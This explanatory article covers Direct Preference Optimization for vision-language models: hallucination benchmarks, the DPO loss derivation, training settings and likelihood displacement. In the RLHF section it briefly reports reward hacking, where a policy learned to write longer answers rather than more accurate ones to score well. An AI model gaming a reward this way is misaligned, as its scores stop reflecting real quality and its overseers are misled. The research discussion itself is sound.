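# Direct Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models

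## Vision-language models, preference data and the benchmarks

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example consists of a prompt and two answers, one labelled preferred and the other dispreferred, and training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the dispreferred one. The method appeared in 2023 for text-only models. Researchers soon applied it to vision-language models, which are language models that also take an image as input and answer in text.

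Research on DPO for vision-language models mainly targeted hallucination, meaning a statement in the answer that the image contradicts or does not support. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had annotators check answers to 146 image questions. The annotators found hallucinations in 45.9% of the answers from GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading vision model at the time, and in 61.0% of those from LLaVA-1.5, an open model used in much of the DPO research.

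### From image to answer

Most vision-language models consist of a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. *BtsPruner* (November 2026), a paper on making such models run more efficiently, still describes this as the usual design.

The encoder is a network that already went through training on images. It divides the picture into a grid of small squares and produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each. A language model can't use these vectors as they stand. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it represents each token by a vector of its own kind and length. The connector translates from one kind to the other. In the first LLaVA model, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, the connector was a single trained matrix $W$. With $Z_v$ for the encoder's vectors,

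$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v,$$

and the language model reads the vectors in $H_v$ as if they were words.

LLaVA-1.5 replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) lists its other parts as the language model Vicuna 1.5 and the image encoder CLIP, which takes images 336 pixels wide and cuts them into squares 14 pixels wide. The resulting 24 by 24 grid turns each image into 576 tokens. *Vision Inference Former* (2026) names another connector, the Q-Former, which some other models use to condense the image into a smaller, fixed number of tokens. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) keeps the LLaVA layout but uses a newer encoder and the language model Qwen3.

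The language model receives the image tokens together with the tokens of the question. It then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text so far and repeats until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, which *LRCP* (2026) writes out for current models. Let $v$ stand for the image, $x$ for the question and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the answer $y$. Then

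$$\pi(y \mid v, x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ means the tokens already written. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid v, x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t}).$$

Suppose a model gives the three words of "It is red" the probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The answer has probability 0.36, and its log-probability is −0.11 − 0.22 − 0.69 = −1.02.

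DPO uses the sum of the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens. Every term is zero or negative, so long answers tend to have much lower log-probabilities than short ones. The sum also weights all tokens equally, whether or not they relate to the image. The answers that Yu and colleagues had people correct averaged 64 words and fewer than three corrected passages, so much of the sum comes from words that nobody corrected.

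### Questions, answers and one wrong colour

Visual question answering is the task of answering a text question about an image. Yes/no questions ("Is there a car in the image?") are the easiest to grade because a program only has to look for one of two words. Short-answer questions require a word, a phrase or the letter of a multiple-choice option, which the program compares with a stored answer. Answers to free-text questions, such as a request to describe the image, range from a sentence to several paragraphs. Grading these answers requires a list of what the image contains, a human reader, or a judge model, which is an AI model that scores answers in place of a person.

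A model that does better than another on one kind of question can do worse on a different kind. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, compared two early models, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA. On yes/no questions about which objects were present, MiniGPT-4 scored 72.5 and LLaVA 66.6. LLaVA scored higher on A-OKVQA, whose questions also require general knowledge, with 50.5 to MiniGPT-4's 38.7.

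A typical hallucination is a small error in a fluent answer. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) asked LLaVA for the colour of the cap on a fire hydrant in a photograph. The cap was yellow, but LLaVA answered that it was red. Another question asked for the gender of the person riding a motorcycle, although the motorcycle in the picture had no rider. LLaVA replied that the rider was a woman.

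### Training on examples, then on comparisons

Developers usually build a model of this kind in two stages, which *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes. They first train the connector alone and leave the language model frozen. Then they train both together on questions or instructions about images, each with an answer to reproduce. This second stage is supervised fine-tuning. Its loss, in the form that *LatentLens* (2026) gives for image captions, is the negative log-probability of the target text:

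$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t}).$$

Lowering this loss makes the given answer more probable, but the loss has no term for wrong answers. If the target is "yellow", then "red" loses probability only because the probabilities of all possible tokens must add up to one. Yu and colleagues attribute hallucination to this lack of negative feedback. Another problem, according to Sun and colleagues, is that whoever writes the target answers does not know what the model can detect in the image. When a target names a detail that the encoder failed to capture, training on it teaches the model to guess.

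Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds the missing comparison between responses. Sun and colleagues were the first to apply it to a vision-language model, using the standard three steps.

The first is the supervised fine-tuning just described. It yields a model that can hold a conversation about an image.

In the second step, people compare answers. Sun's team sampled answers from the fine-tuned model and paid crowdworkers about $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons. The workers had to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations and to consider helpfulness only in a tie. The team then trained a reward model on these choices. It has the same architecture as the vision-language model, except that it outputs a single number, $r(v, x, y)$, as the score of an answer. With $y^+$ for the preferred answer and $y^-$ for the dispreferred one, the loss is

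$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(v, x, y^+) - r(v, x, y^-)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts a difference in score into the probability that people prefer the first answer. Equal scores give 0.5, and a two-point lead for the first answer gives 0.88. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other's.

The third step optimises the model against those scores. The model in training, called the policy, writes answers to fresh questions, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher scores. The quantity to maximise is

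$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(v, x, y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The expectation is taken over questions and the policy's own answers. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before this step. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the reference model's, and the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized. The penalty guards against reward hacking, in which the policy learns to produce answers that score well without being better. In Sun's first runs, for example, the policy learned to write longer answers instead of more accurate ones.

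DPO keeps the first step and the human comparisons, but drops the separate reward model of the second step and the reinforcement learning loop of the third. It can do this because it expresses the reward in terms of the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to an answer, so the comparisons can train the policy directly.

DPO needs only two models, the policy and a frozen copy of it called the reference model. Sun's team had to fit these and two more, a reward model and a value model that estimates future reward, into the memory of one processor. Yu and colleagues used a variant of DPO to train all the parameters of their model in under an hour on eight graphics processors, with 1,400 corrected answers.

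DPO trains on preference pairs, each made up of an image, a question, a preferred answer and a dispreferred one. For the hydrant, "The cap is yellow" would be the preferred answer and "The cap is red" the dispreferred one. In the basic method, the pairs are fixed before training starts. Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024) count this as a disadvantage in the Apple study *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, because the stored answers stay the same as the policy changes during training.

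### How researchers score the results

The oldest measure of hallucination in image descriptions is CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) built it on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. A program picks out the object words in a caption, maps synonyms to the 80 kinds ("player" counts as a person) and checks them against the image's labels and human-written captions. It needs both sources because, for example, people call a coffee table a "table", but the COCO labels cover only dining tables.

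CHAIR measures both the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image (CHAIR<sub>i</sub>) and the share of sentences that mention at least one such object (CHAIR<sub>s</sub>). For example, one captioning model described a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the image contained no bench. One of the three mentioned objects was absent, so CHAIR<sub>i</sub> was 0.33 and CHAIR<sub>s</sub> was 1.00. Current models write far more than one sentence. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) allows descriptions of up to 512 tokens and computes CHAIR<sub>s</sub> as the share of whole descriptions, rather than sentences, that mention at least one absent object.

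Object HalBench applies the same idea to detailed descriptions. In Yu and colleagues' version, the model describes 300 COCO images in response to eight differently worded requests, and ChatGPT extracts the objects from its descriptions. The mention-level rate is the share of object mentions that are false. The response-level rate is the share of responses with a false object, among those that mention any COCO object. Some papers, including *HII-DPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), print these two rates under the CHAIR names. *HII-DPO* reports a response-level rate of 52.7% and a mention-level rate of 28.0% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 before any preference training.

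A model can improve on all these rates by naming fewer objects. This can be detected with object coverage, the share of the objects known to be in the image that the description mentions. If annotators list eight objects and a description names five, four of them correctly, coverage is 50% and CHAIR<sub>i</sub> is 20%. Amirloo and colleagues report coverage on COCO images and call it recall.

Coverage is also one of the scores in AMBER, a benchmark of 1,004 images that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, annotated by hand. It uses no judge model. For its free-text part the model receives the request "Describe this image." and a program computes four averages over the descriptions:

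- CHAIR, the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image
- Cover, which is object coverage
- Hal, the share of descriptions with at least one absent object
- Cog, the share of mentioned objects that appear on a list of things annotators thought a model would wrongly imagine in that scene

LLaVA-1.5 scored 7.8% on CHAIR, 51.0% on Cover, 36.4% on Hal and 4.2% on Cog.

AMBER's other part consists of yes/no questions about objects' presence, state, number and actions, and about whether two objects touch. The main metric is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall as $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$. Precision $P$ is the share of the model's "no" answers that are right, and recall $R$ is the share of questions whose true answer is "no" that the model gets right. The overall AMBER score is the average of this F1 and 100 minus CHAIR.

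POPE, the Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation of Li and colleagues, consists of yes/no questions about objects. The standard set has 500 COCO images with six questions each, three about objects in the picture and three about absent ones. The absent objects are chosen at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset, or from those that most often appear alongside what is in the picture. The last two options are harder because models tend to invent common objects. In the four models Li and colleagues examined, about half of the hallucinated objects were among COCO's ten most frequent. POPE also reports F1, but with "yes" as the positive class. One early model answered "yes" every time, which gave it 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 66.7, a useful baseline for reading POPE scores.

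MMHal-Bench and LLaVA-Bench both use a judge model to grade free-text answers. MMHal-Bench, from Sun and colleagues, has 96 questions of eight types, including counting, comparison, spatial relations and questions about things that aren't in the image. Its judge, GPT-4, rates each answer from 0 to 6 using a list of the image's contents and a human-written answer, without access to the image itself. Answers with a hallucination get 0 to 2, depending on how informative they are, and answers without one get 3 or more. Researchers report the average rating and often the share of answers with a hallucination.

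LLaVA-Bench measures general helpfulness. *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) describes its two sets, one with 90 instructions on 30 COCO images and the other, called In-the-Wild, with 60 questions on 24 images. GPT-4 rates the model's answer and a reference answer from 1 to 10, as *Large Multimodal Models* (2023) explains for the COCO set. The score is the model's rating as a percentage of the reference answer's rating. A text-only GPT-4 writes the reference answers. Scores can exceed 100, and the smaller of the two models that Sun's team trained with RLHF reached 109.5 on the complex reasoning questions.

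TextVQA and GQA test whether a model still answers ordinary questions correctly after preference training. TextVQA questions require reading text in the picture, such as a sign or a label. GQA questions are about objects, their properties and their relations, and often require several steps of reasoning. Both benchmarks require short answers and are scored by accuracy.

| Measure | Form of answer | Reported figure | Better |
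|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR | description | CHAIR<sub>i</sub>, CHAIR<sub>s</sub> | lower |
| Object HalBench | description | response-level and mention-level rates | lower |
| Object coverage | description | Cover or recall | higher |
| AMBER, free-text part | description | CHAIR, Hal, Cog | lower |
| AMBER, yes/no part | yes/no | F1, accuracy | higher |
| AMBER score | both | average of F1 and 100 − CHAIR | higher |
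| POPE | yes/no | F1 | higher |
| MMHal-Bench | free text | rating from 0 to 6 | higher |
| MMHal-Bench | free text | hallucination rate | lower |
| LLaVA-Bench | free text | percentage of the reference rating | higher |
| TextVQA, GQA | short answer | accuracy | higher |

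## The training objective with an image in the prompt

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) derives the DPO loss from the RLHF objective. It solves that objective in closed form and uses the solution to rewrite the reward model's loss in terms of the policy.

Their prompts were text only. With an image in the prompt, the probabilities also depend on the image, but the algebra stays the same. The notation here follows *MDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which writes the loss for vision-language models with $m$ for the image and $q$ for the question (the $v$ and $x$ of the earlier formulas).

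### From the reward to the loss

Take one image and one question, and suppose that a reward function $r(m,q,y)$ gives every possible answer $y$ a score. Written out as a sum over answers, the RLHF objective for a policy $\pi$ is then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid m,q)\left[ r(m,q,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m,q)} \right].$$

The second term in the bracket gives the KL penalty. Without that penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. With it, the best policy is

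$$\pi^*(y \mid m,q) = \frac{1}{Z(m,q)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m,q)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(m,q,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where

$$Z(m,q) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m,q)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(m,q,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

makes the probabilities add up to one. So the best policy takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescales.

To see that no other policy does better, substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective, which becomes

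$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(m,q) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $J$ is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Suppose the image shows a red bus and the question is "What colour is the bus?" The reference model gives "red" a probability of 0.20, "blue" 0.40 and all other answers together 0.40. Let $\beta$ be 0.1, and let the reward be 0.1 for "red" and 0 for everything else. The factor for "red" is $\exp(0.1/0.1) \approx 2.718$, which turns 0.20 into 0.544. The other factors are 1, so the total $Z$ is 1.344. Dividing by $Z$ gives probabilities of about 0.405 for "red", 0.298 for "blue" and 0.298 for all other answers together.

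A policy that always answered "red" would get the full reward of 0.1. But its KL divergence from the reference model would be $\log 5$, or 1.61, so the penalty would be 0.161 and its total would be −0.061, compared with 0.030 for the ideal policy.

This solution is no use for training as it stands. Nobody knows the reward function, and $Z$ is a sum over every answer the model could write. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about $10^{45}$ possible answers of ten tokens. Rafailov and colleagues got around both problems by solving the equation for the reward instead:

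$$r(m,q,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m,q)} + \beta \log Z(m,q).$$

For "red" the two terms are 0.070 and 0.030, which add up to the original 0.1. For "blue" they are −0.030 and 0.030, which add up to 0.

The human comparisons come in through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of pairwise contests. The reward model's loss already relies on it. The probability that people choose $y^+$ over $y^-$ is

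$$p(y^+ \succ y^- \mid m,q) = \sigma\big(r(m,q,y^+) - r(m,q,y^-)\big).$$

In the bus example the difference in reward is 0.1, so people would choose "red" over "blue" only 52.5% of the time.

The Bradley-Terry formula uses the difference between the two answers' rewards. When we substitute the expression for the reward, both rewards contain the term $\beta \log Z(m,q)$. The two answers share the same image and question, so these terms cancel, leaving an expression that contains only the optimal policy and the reference model. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* that the terms do not cancel in pairs that vary the image.

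The last step puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. Taking the negative logarithm and averaging over the dataset gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid m,q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid m,q)}\right)\right].$$

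Each of the two terms inside $\sigma$ is the implicit reward of an answer, which is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The difference between the two rewards is the reward margin. The loss is small when the margin is large and positive.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that dropping $Z$ from the reward changes neither the human choices it predicts nor its optimal policy, because both are the same for any two reward functions that differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt. If the reference model gives every answer some probability, one member of each family of such functions has exactly the form of an implicit reward.

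The original DPO paper also tested how well DPO pursues the RLHF objective, using a task with a known reward. GPT-2-large, a small language model, had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. The test covered 22 training runs with various methods and penalty strengths. At every level of KL divergence, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier. This was an easy task with a single measurable goal, so the result is weak evidence of how well DPO works for long answers to questions about images.

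### The loss on the bus question

Before the first update, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards and the margin between them are zero, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.693$. Suppose that after some training, the probabilities are those in the last column.

| Answer | Reference model | Ideal policy for the assumed reward | Policy after some training |
|---|---|---|---|
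| "red" (preferred) | 0.20 | 0.405 | 0.30 |
| "blue" (dispreferred) | 0.40 | 0.298 | 0.15 |
| all other answers | 0.40 | 0.298 | 0.55 |

The implicit reward is $0.1 \times \log(0.30/0.20) \approx 0.041$ for "red" and $0.1 \times \log(0.15/0.40) \approx -0.098$ for "blue". The margin is about 0.139, which gives a loss of about 0.626.

The trained policy looks quite different from the ideal one. "Blue" lost 0.25 of probability, but only 0.10 of that went to "red", and the other 0.15 went to answers outside the pair. The loss does not penalize this, because it depends only on the ratio of "red" to "blue" compared with the same ratio in the reference model. A policy with "red" at 0.10 and "blue" at 0.05 would have the same loss, even though the preferred answer would be less probable than before training.

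For the same reason, a positive margin doesn't mean the model gives the right answer. When the probability of "red" is 0.30 and that of "blue" is 0.35, the margin is 0.054, but "blue" is still more probable.

### The gradient, term by term

Training changes the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, which is the opposite of the gradient. Writing $\hat r_\theta$ for the implicit reward, the gradient is

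$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(m,q,y^-) - \hat r_\theta(m,q,y^+)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid m,q) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid m,q)\big)\Big].$$

Each update moves the parameters along $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid m,q)$, the direction that raises the preferred answer's log-probability fastest. The term for $y^-$ has a minus sign, so the same update also moves them in the direction that lowers the dispreferred answer's log-probability. With only the preferred-answer term, the update would be supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answer.

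The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ in front gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is 0.5 when the margin is zero and approaches 1 when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly by a wide margin. It approaches 0 when they rank the pair correctly by a wide margin, so pairs that the policy has already learned have little further effect.

On the bus question, the weight falls only from 0.5 at the start to 0.465 for the policy in the table. If training had instead moved the probabilities the wrong way, to 0.10 for "red" and 0.60 for "blue", the weight would be 0.527. The weight varies much more for longer answers because their log-probabilities are sums over many tokens. If the log-ratios of two descriptions differ by 30 in favour of the preferred one, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 3 and the weight is 0.047. If they differ by 30 in favour of the rejected one, the weight is 0.953.

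Rafailov and colleagues found that this weight matters when they compared DPO with an unweighted method that raises the log-probability of preferred answers and lowers that of dispreferred ones. On a summarisation task, the model trained with the unweighted method broke down, and one of its summaries consisted mostly of the word "when" repeated. This may be because the unweighted method can keep lowering the probability of an answer that is already very improbable.

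### What β controls

In the DPO loss, $\beta$ multiplies the log-ratios and, as in the RLHF objective, limits how far the policy moves from the reference model. A pair's weight falls to about 0.12 at a margin of 2, which requires the log-ratios to differ by 4 when $\beta = 0.5$ and by 20 when $\beta = 0.1$. A low $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move much further from the reference model before the pairs lose their influence.

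The effect on the final policy follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. If people choose $y^+$ over $y^-$ with probability $p$, the loss for that pair is lowest when training has multiplied the odds of $y^+$ against $y^-$ by

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose that 60% of people chose "red" over "blue", and that the reference model's odds of "red" against "blue" are 0.5. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor multiplying these odds is 2.25, which raises them to about 1.1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 58 and the odds rise to about 29, so a mild human preference can turn into a near-certain answer.

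Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ by default and 0.5 for summarisation, and 0.1 became the usual choice. In the text-only experiments of *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) found that the best value depends on how much the two answers in a pair differ. They trained small language models on two sets of dialogue data with the same preferred answers. In one set, the dispreferred answers were nearly as good as the preferred ones. In the other, they came from a small fine-tuned model and differed more. When the answers were close, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the rate at which GPT-4 favoured the trained model's answers from 42% to 33%. When they were further apart, a higher $\beta$ tended to help. Wu and colleagues therefore vary $\beta$ during training, raising it for batches with large reward margins and lowering it for batches with small ones.

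If the result carries over to images, it favours a low $\beta$ for pairs that differ in a single corrected word, such as the colour of a hydrant's cap. But performance isn't always sensitive to $\beta$. *TrueBrief* (2026), also text-only, tried five values from 0.2 to 0.6 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model for summarisation, and the faithfulness scores all lay between 0.634 and 0.651. Developers still tune $\beta$, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports sweeps over it, the learning rate and the batch size for an open multimodal model.

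### The training loop

DPO needs no new answers during training, so the loop resembles supervised fine-tuning. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used open-source implementation, covers vision-language models as well as text-only ones. The procedure is as follows:

1. Make a frozen copy of the model to serve as the reference model.
2. Draw a batch of preference pairs, each with its image, question and two answers.
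3. Run the policy on the image and question followed by the preferred answer, and again with the dispreferred one. Add up the log-probabilities of the answer tokens. The image and question tokens serve as context and don't count towards the sum.
4. Do the same with the reference model.
5. Compute the margin and the loss, and update the policy's parameters.
6. Repeat with the next batch, usually going through the whole dataset one to three times.

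The reference model's log-probabilities never change, so a developer can compute them all before training and then keep only the policy in memory. Hugging Face's training software cuts off sequences longer than 1,024 tokens by default, and a single LLaVA-1.5 image takes up 576. Cutting into the image tokens causes errors, so Hugging Face advises turning the limit off for vision-language models.

The choice of reference model also needs care. When the supervised fine-tuned model that had written the dataset's answers was available, Rafailov and colleagues used it as the reference. Otherwise, they fine-tuned a model on the preferred answers and used that, to bring the reference closer to the model that had written the answers.

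Most published runs on vision-language models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead of updating all the parameters. LoRA freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction $BA$ to add to it, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. The rank is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it has 16.8 million entries, while $B$ and $A$ at rank 64 have about 524,000 together. LoRA also saves memory in DPO, because switching off the corrections turns the policy back into the reference model, so a second copy of the model isn't needed.

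In a typical experiment, Wang and colleagues' *MDPO* trained two models, of 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 pairs for three epochs (passes through the data), with 32 pairs per batch. They report that most earlier work also used around 10,000 pairs. Liu and colleagues used 21,400 pairs, two epochs and batches of 64. *DA-DPO* (2026) used 180,000 pairs but only one epoch, which took about seven hours for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5.

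Training settings have changed little with newer models. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) uses the same learning rate, number of epochs and adapter rank as *MDPO* two years earlier. *World Models in Words* (2026) applied DPO to Qwen2.5-VL, a newer open model, to train it on consistent descriptions of physical events. *Context Blindness in DPO* (Ko et al., 2026) trained LLaVA-1.5 and a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on four consumer graphics cards.

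| Run | Epochs | Learning rate | β | Adapter rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (*MDPO*) | 3 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | 64 |
| *DA-DPO*, LLaVA-1.5 | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.2 | 32 |
| *World Models in Words* | 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 16 |
| Ko et al. | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 128 |
| *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* | 3 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | 64 |

Training all the parameters calls for a lower learning rate than training adapters, for which about 1 × 10⁻⁵ is recommended. *DA-DPO* used 5 × 10⁻⁷ to train all the parameters of LLaVA-OneVision, and Hugging Face's default is 1 × 10⁻⁶.

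The placement of the adapters limits what training can change. Ko et al. put them only in the language model, and *P²-DPO* (2026) puts them only in the language model's attention layers, which control how each token draws on the others. Preference training of this kind can change how the model uses the vectors it gets from the image, but it can't recover a detail that the encoder failed to capture.

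During training, the software logs the two implicit rewards, the margin between them, and the share of pairs with a positive margin. These figures show whether the policy is learning the pairs, but they don't measure hallucination on new images.

### What the derivation assumes

DPO has the same optimum as RLHF only under certain conditions. The first is that human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a single score and so rules out circular preferences. If annotators prefer a short description to a detailed one, the detailed one to a cautious one, and the cautious one to the short one, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the model doesn't allow ties, and that the preferences must come from the same distribution as the training data.

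Training also needs enough data to estimate how strong each preference is. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that if people always choose $y^+$ over $y^-$, the Bradley-Terry model needs an infinite difference in reward to explain it. The optimal policy then gives $y^-$ a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. This can also happen by chance in a small dataset. Even if only 80% of people prefer "red", a handful of labels may all favour it, and the model is then trained as if everyone did.

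This is a realistic worry for vision-language models. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, builds one pair per prompt, so each comparison has a single label. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as long as the margin grows. In practice, the small learning rate and few epochs do much to keep the policy near the reference model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF suffers less from the problem because its separate reward model tends to underfit, which keeps the rewards finite. Their alternative, IPO, replaces the logistic loss with a squared error that has a finite target.

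The derivation also assumes that the policy can reach the optimum because it can represent any distribution over answers. Real models have far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompts and answers, and changing one answer's probability changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) constructs a case in which this limitation makes DPO harmful even with unlimited, error-free data.

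The example has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The reference model gives each the same probability, so the average reward is 2. The policy has only one adjustable parameter, and any change that raises the first answer's probability lowers the second's. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third. People prefer the first, so DPO raises its probability and lowers that of the second, which is the best of the three. If the probabilities move to about 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31, the average reward falls to about 1.88. RLHF with the true reward would not lower the average, because it could leave the policy unchanged.

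Gopalan and colleagues' analysis is accurate for large $\beta$, where the policy stays very close to the reference model, so it doesn't predict how often this happens at the usual value of 0.1. But it does show that the mix of comparisons in the dataset can affect the result, even when every label is correct.

Finally, the reference model has to give both answers a reasonable probability. The implicit reward divides by that probability, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that the reward is undefined when that probability is zero and poorly calibrated when it is very small.

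## What happens to the probabilities of answers during training

The DPO loss can fall while the preferred answer becomes less probable, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. Suppose further training on the bus question lowers the probability of "red" to 0.10 and of "blue" to 0.02, leaving 0.88 for all other answers. The implicit reward is then $0.1 \times \log(0.10/0.20) \approx -0.069$ for "red" and $0.1 \times \log(0.02/0.40) \approx -0.300$ for "blue". The margin is about 0.230 and the loss about 0.585, compared with 0.139 and 0.626 when "red" was at 0.30. The loss has fallen even though "red" is half as probable as it was before training.

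Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, gave the name likelihood displacement to a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred answers while the loss improves. They call the displacement benign if the probability goes to answers that are about as good, such as "The bus is red", and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones, such as "green". Their experiments used text-only models. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes likelihood displacement as a critical issue for DPO and its variants.

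### When an update lowers the preferred answer

Write $g^+$ and $g^-$ for the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. A small step of plain gradient descent on one pair moves the parameters along $g^+ - g^-$. Up to a shared positive factor, the log-probabilities then change by

$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+) \propto \|g^+\|^2 - \langle g^+, g^- \rangle, \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y^-) \propto \langle g^+, g^- \rangle - \|g^-\|^2.$$

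The difference between the changes in the preferred and dispreferred answers is $\|g^+ - g^-\|^2$, which is never negative, so the step widens the margin unless the gradients are equal. But the preferred answer gains only if $\|g^+\|^2$ is larger than the inner product $\langle g^+, g^- \rangle$, which is large when both gradients are long and point in similar directions. For example, with $g^+ = (1, 0)$ and $g^- = (2, 1)$, the preferred answer changes by −1 and the dispreferred one by −3, so both fall while the margin grows by 2.

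Displacement arises because the answers share parameters. If the model had a separate adjustable score for every answer to the bus question, the update would raise the score of "red", lower that of "blue" and leave the rest unchanged, so the probability of "red" would have to rise.

### The experiments with single words

Razin and colleagues first tested a very simple case of preference training. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model indicated with a single token whether it agreed. They fine-tuned three language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on the preferred tokens, then trained each with DPO on one prompt. They repeated this for ten prompts and averaged the results.

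| Model | Preferred | Dispreferred | Probability of the preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

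The second figure in each row is the lowest value during training. When the two tokens had opposite meanings, much of the probability went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". When they had similar meanings, it often went to the opposite of the preferred answer. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more probable.

Earlier work had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long answers, large numbers of training examples, or prior supervised fine-tuning. These runs used a single training example with one-token answers, and displacement also occurred without the fine-tuning.

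A language model condenses the text so far into a vector $h$, called the hidden embedding, and scores each token $z$ in its vocabulary by taking the inner product of $h$ with that token's own vector $W_z$. To favour "No" over "Never", training moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$, which changes the scores of other tokens too. Whatever the two token vectors have in common cancels out in the subtraction, and the remainder may point towards "Yes", in which case training raises the score of "Yes" as well.

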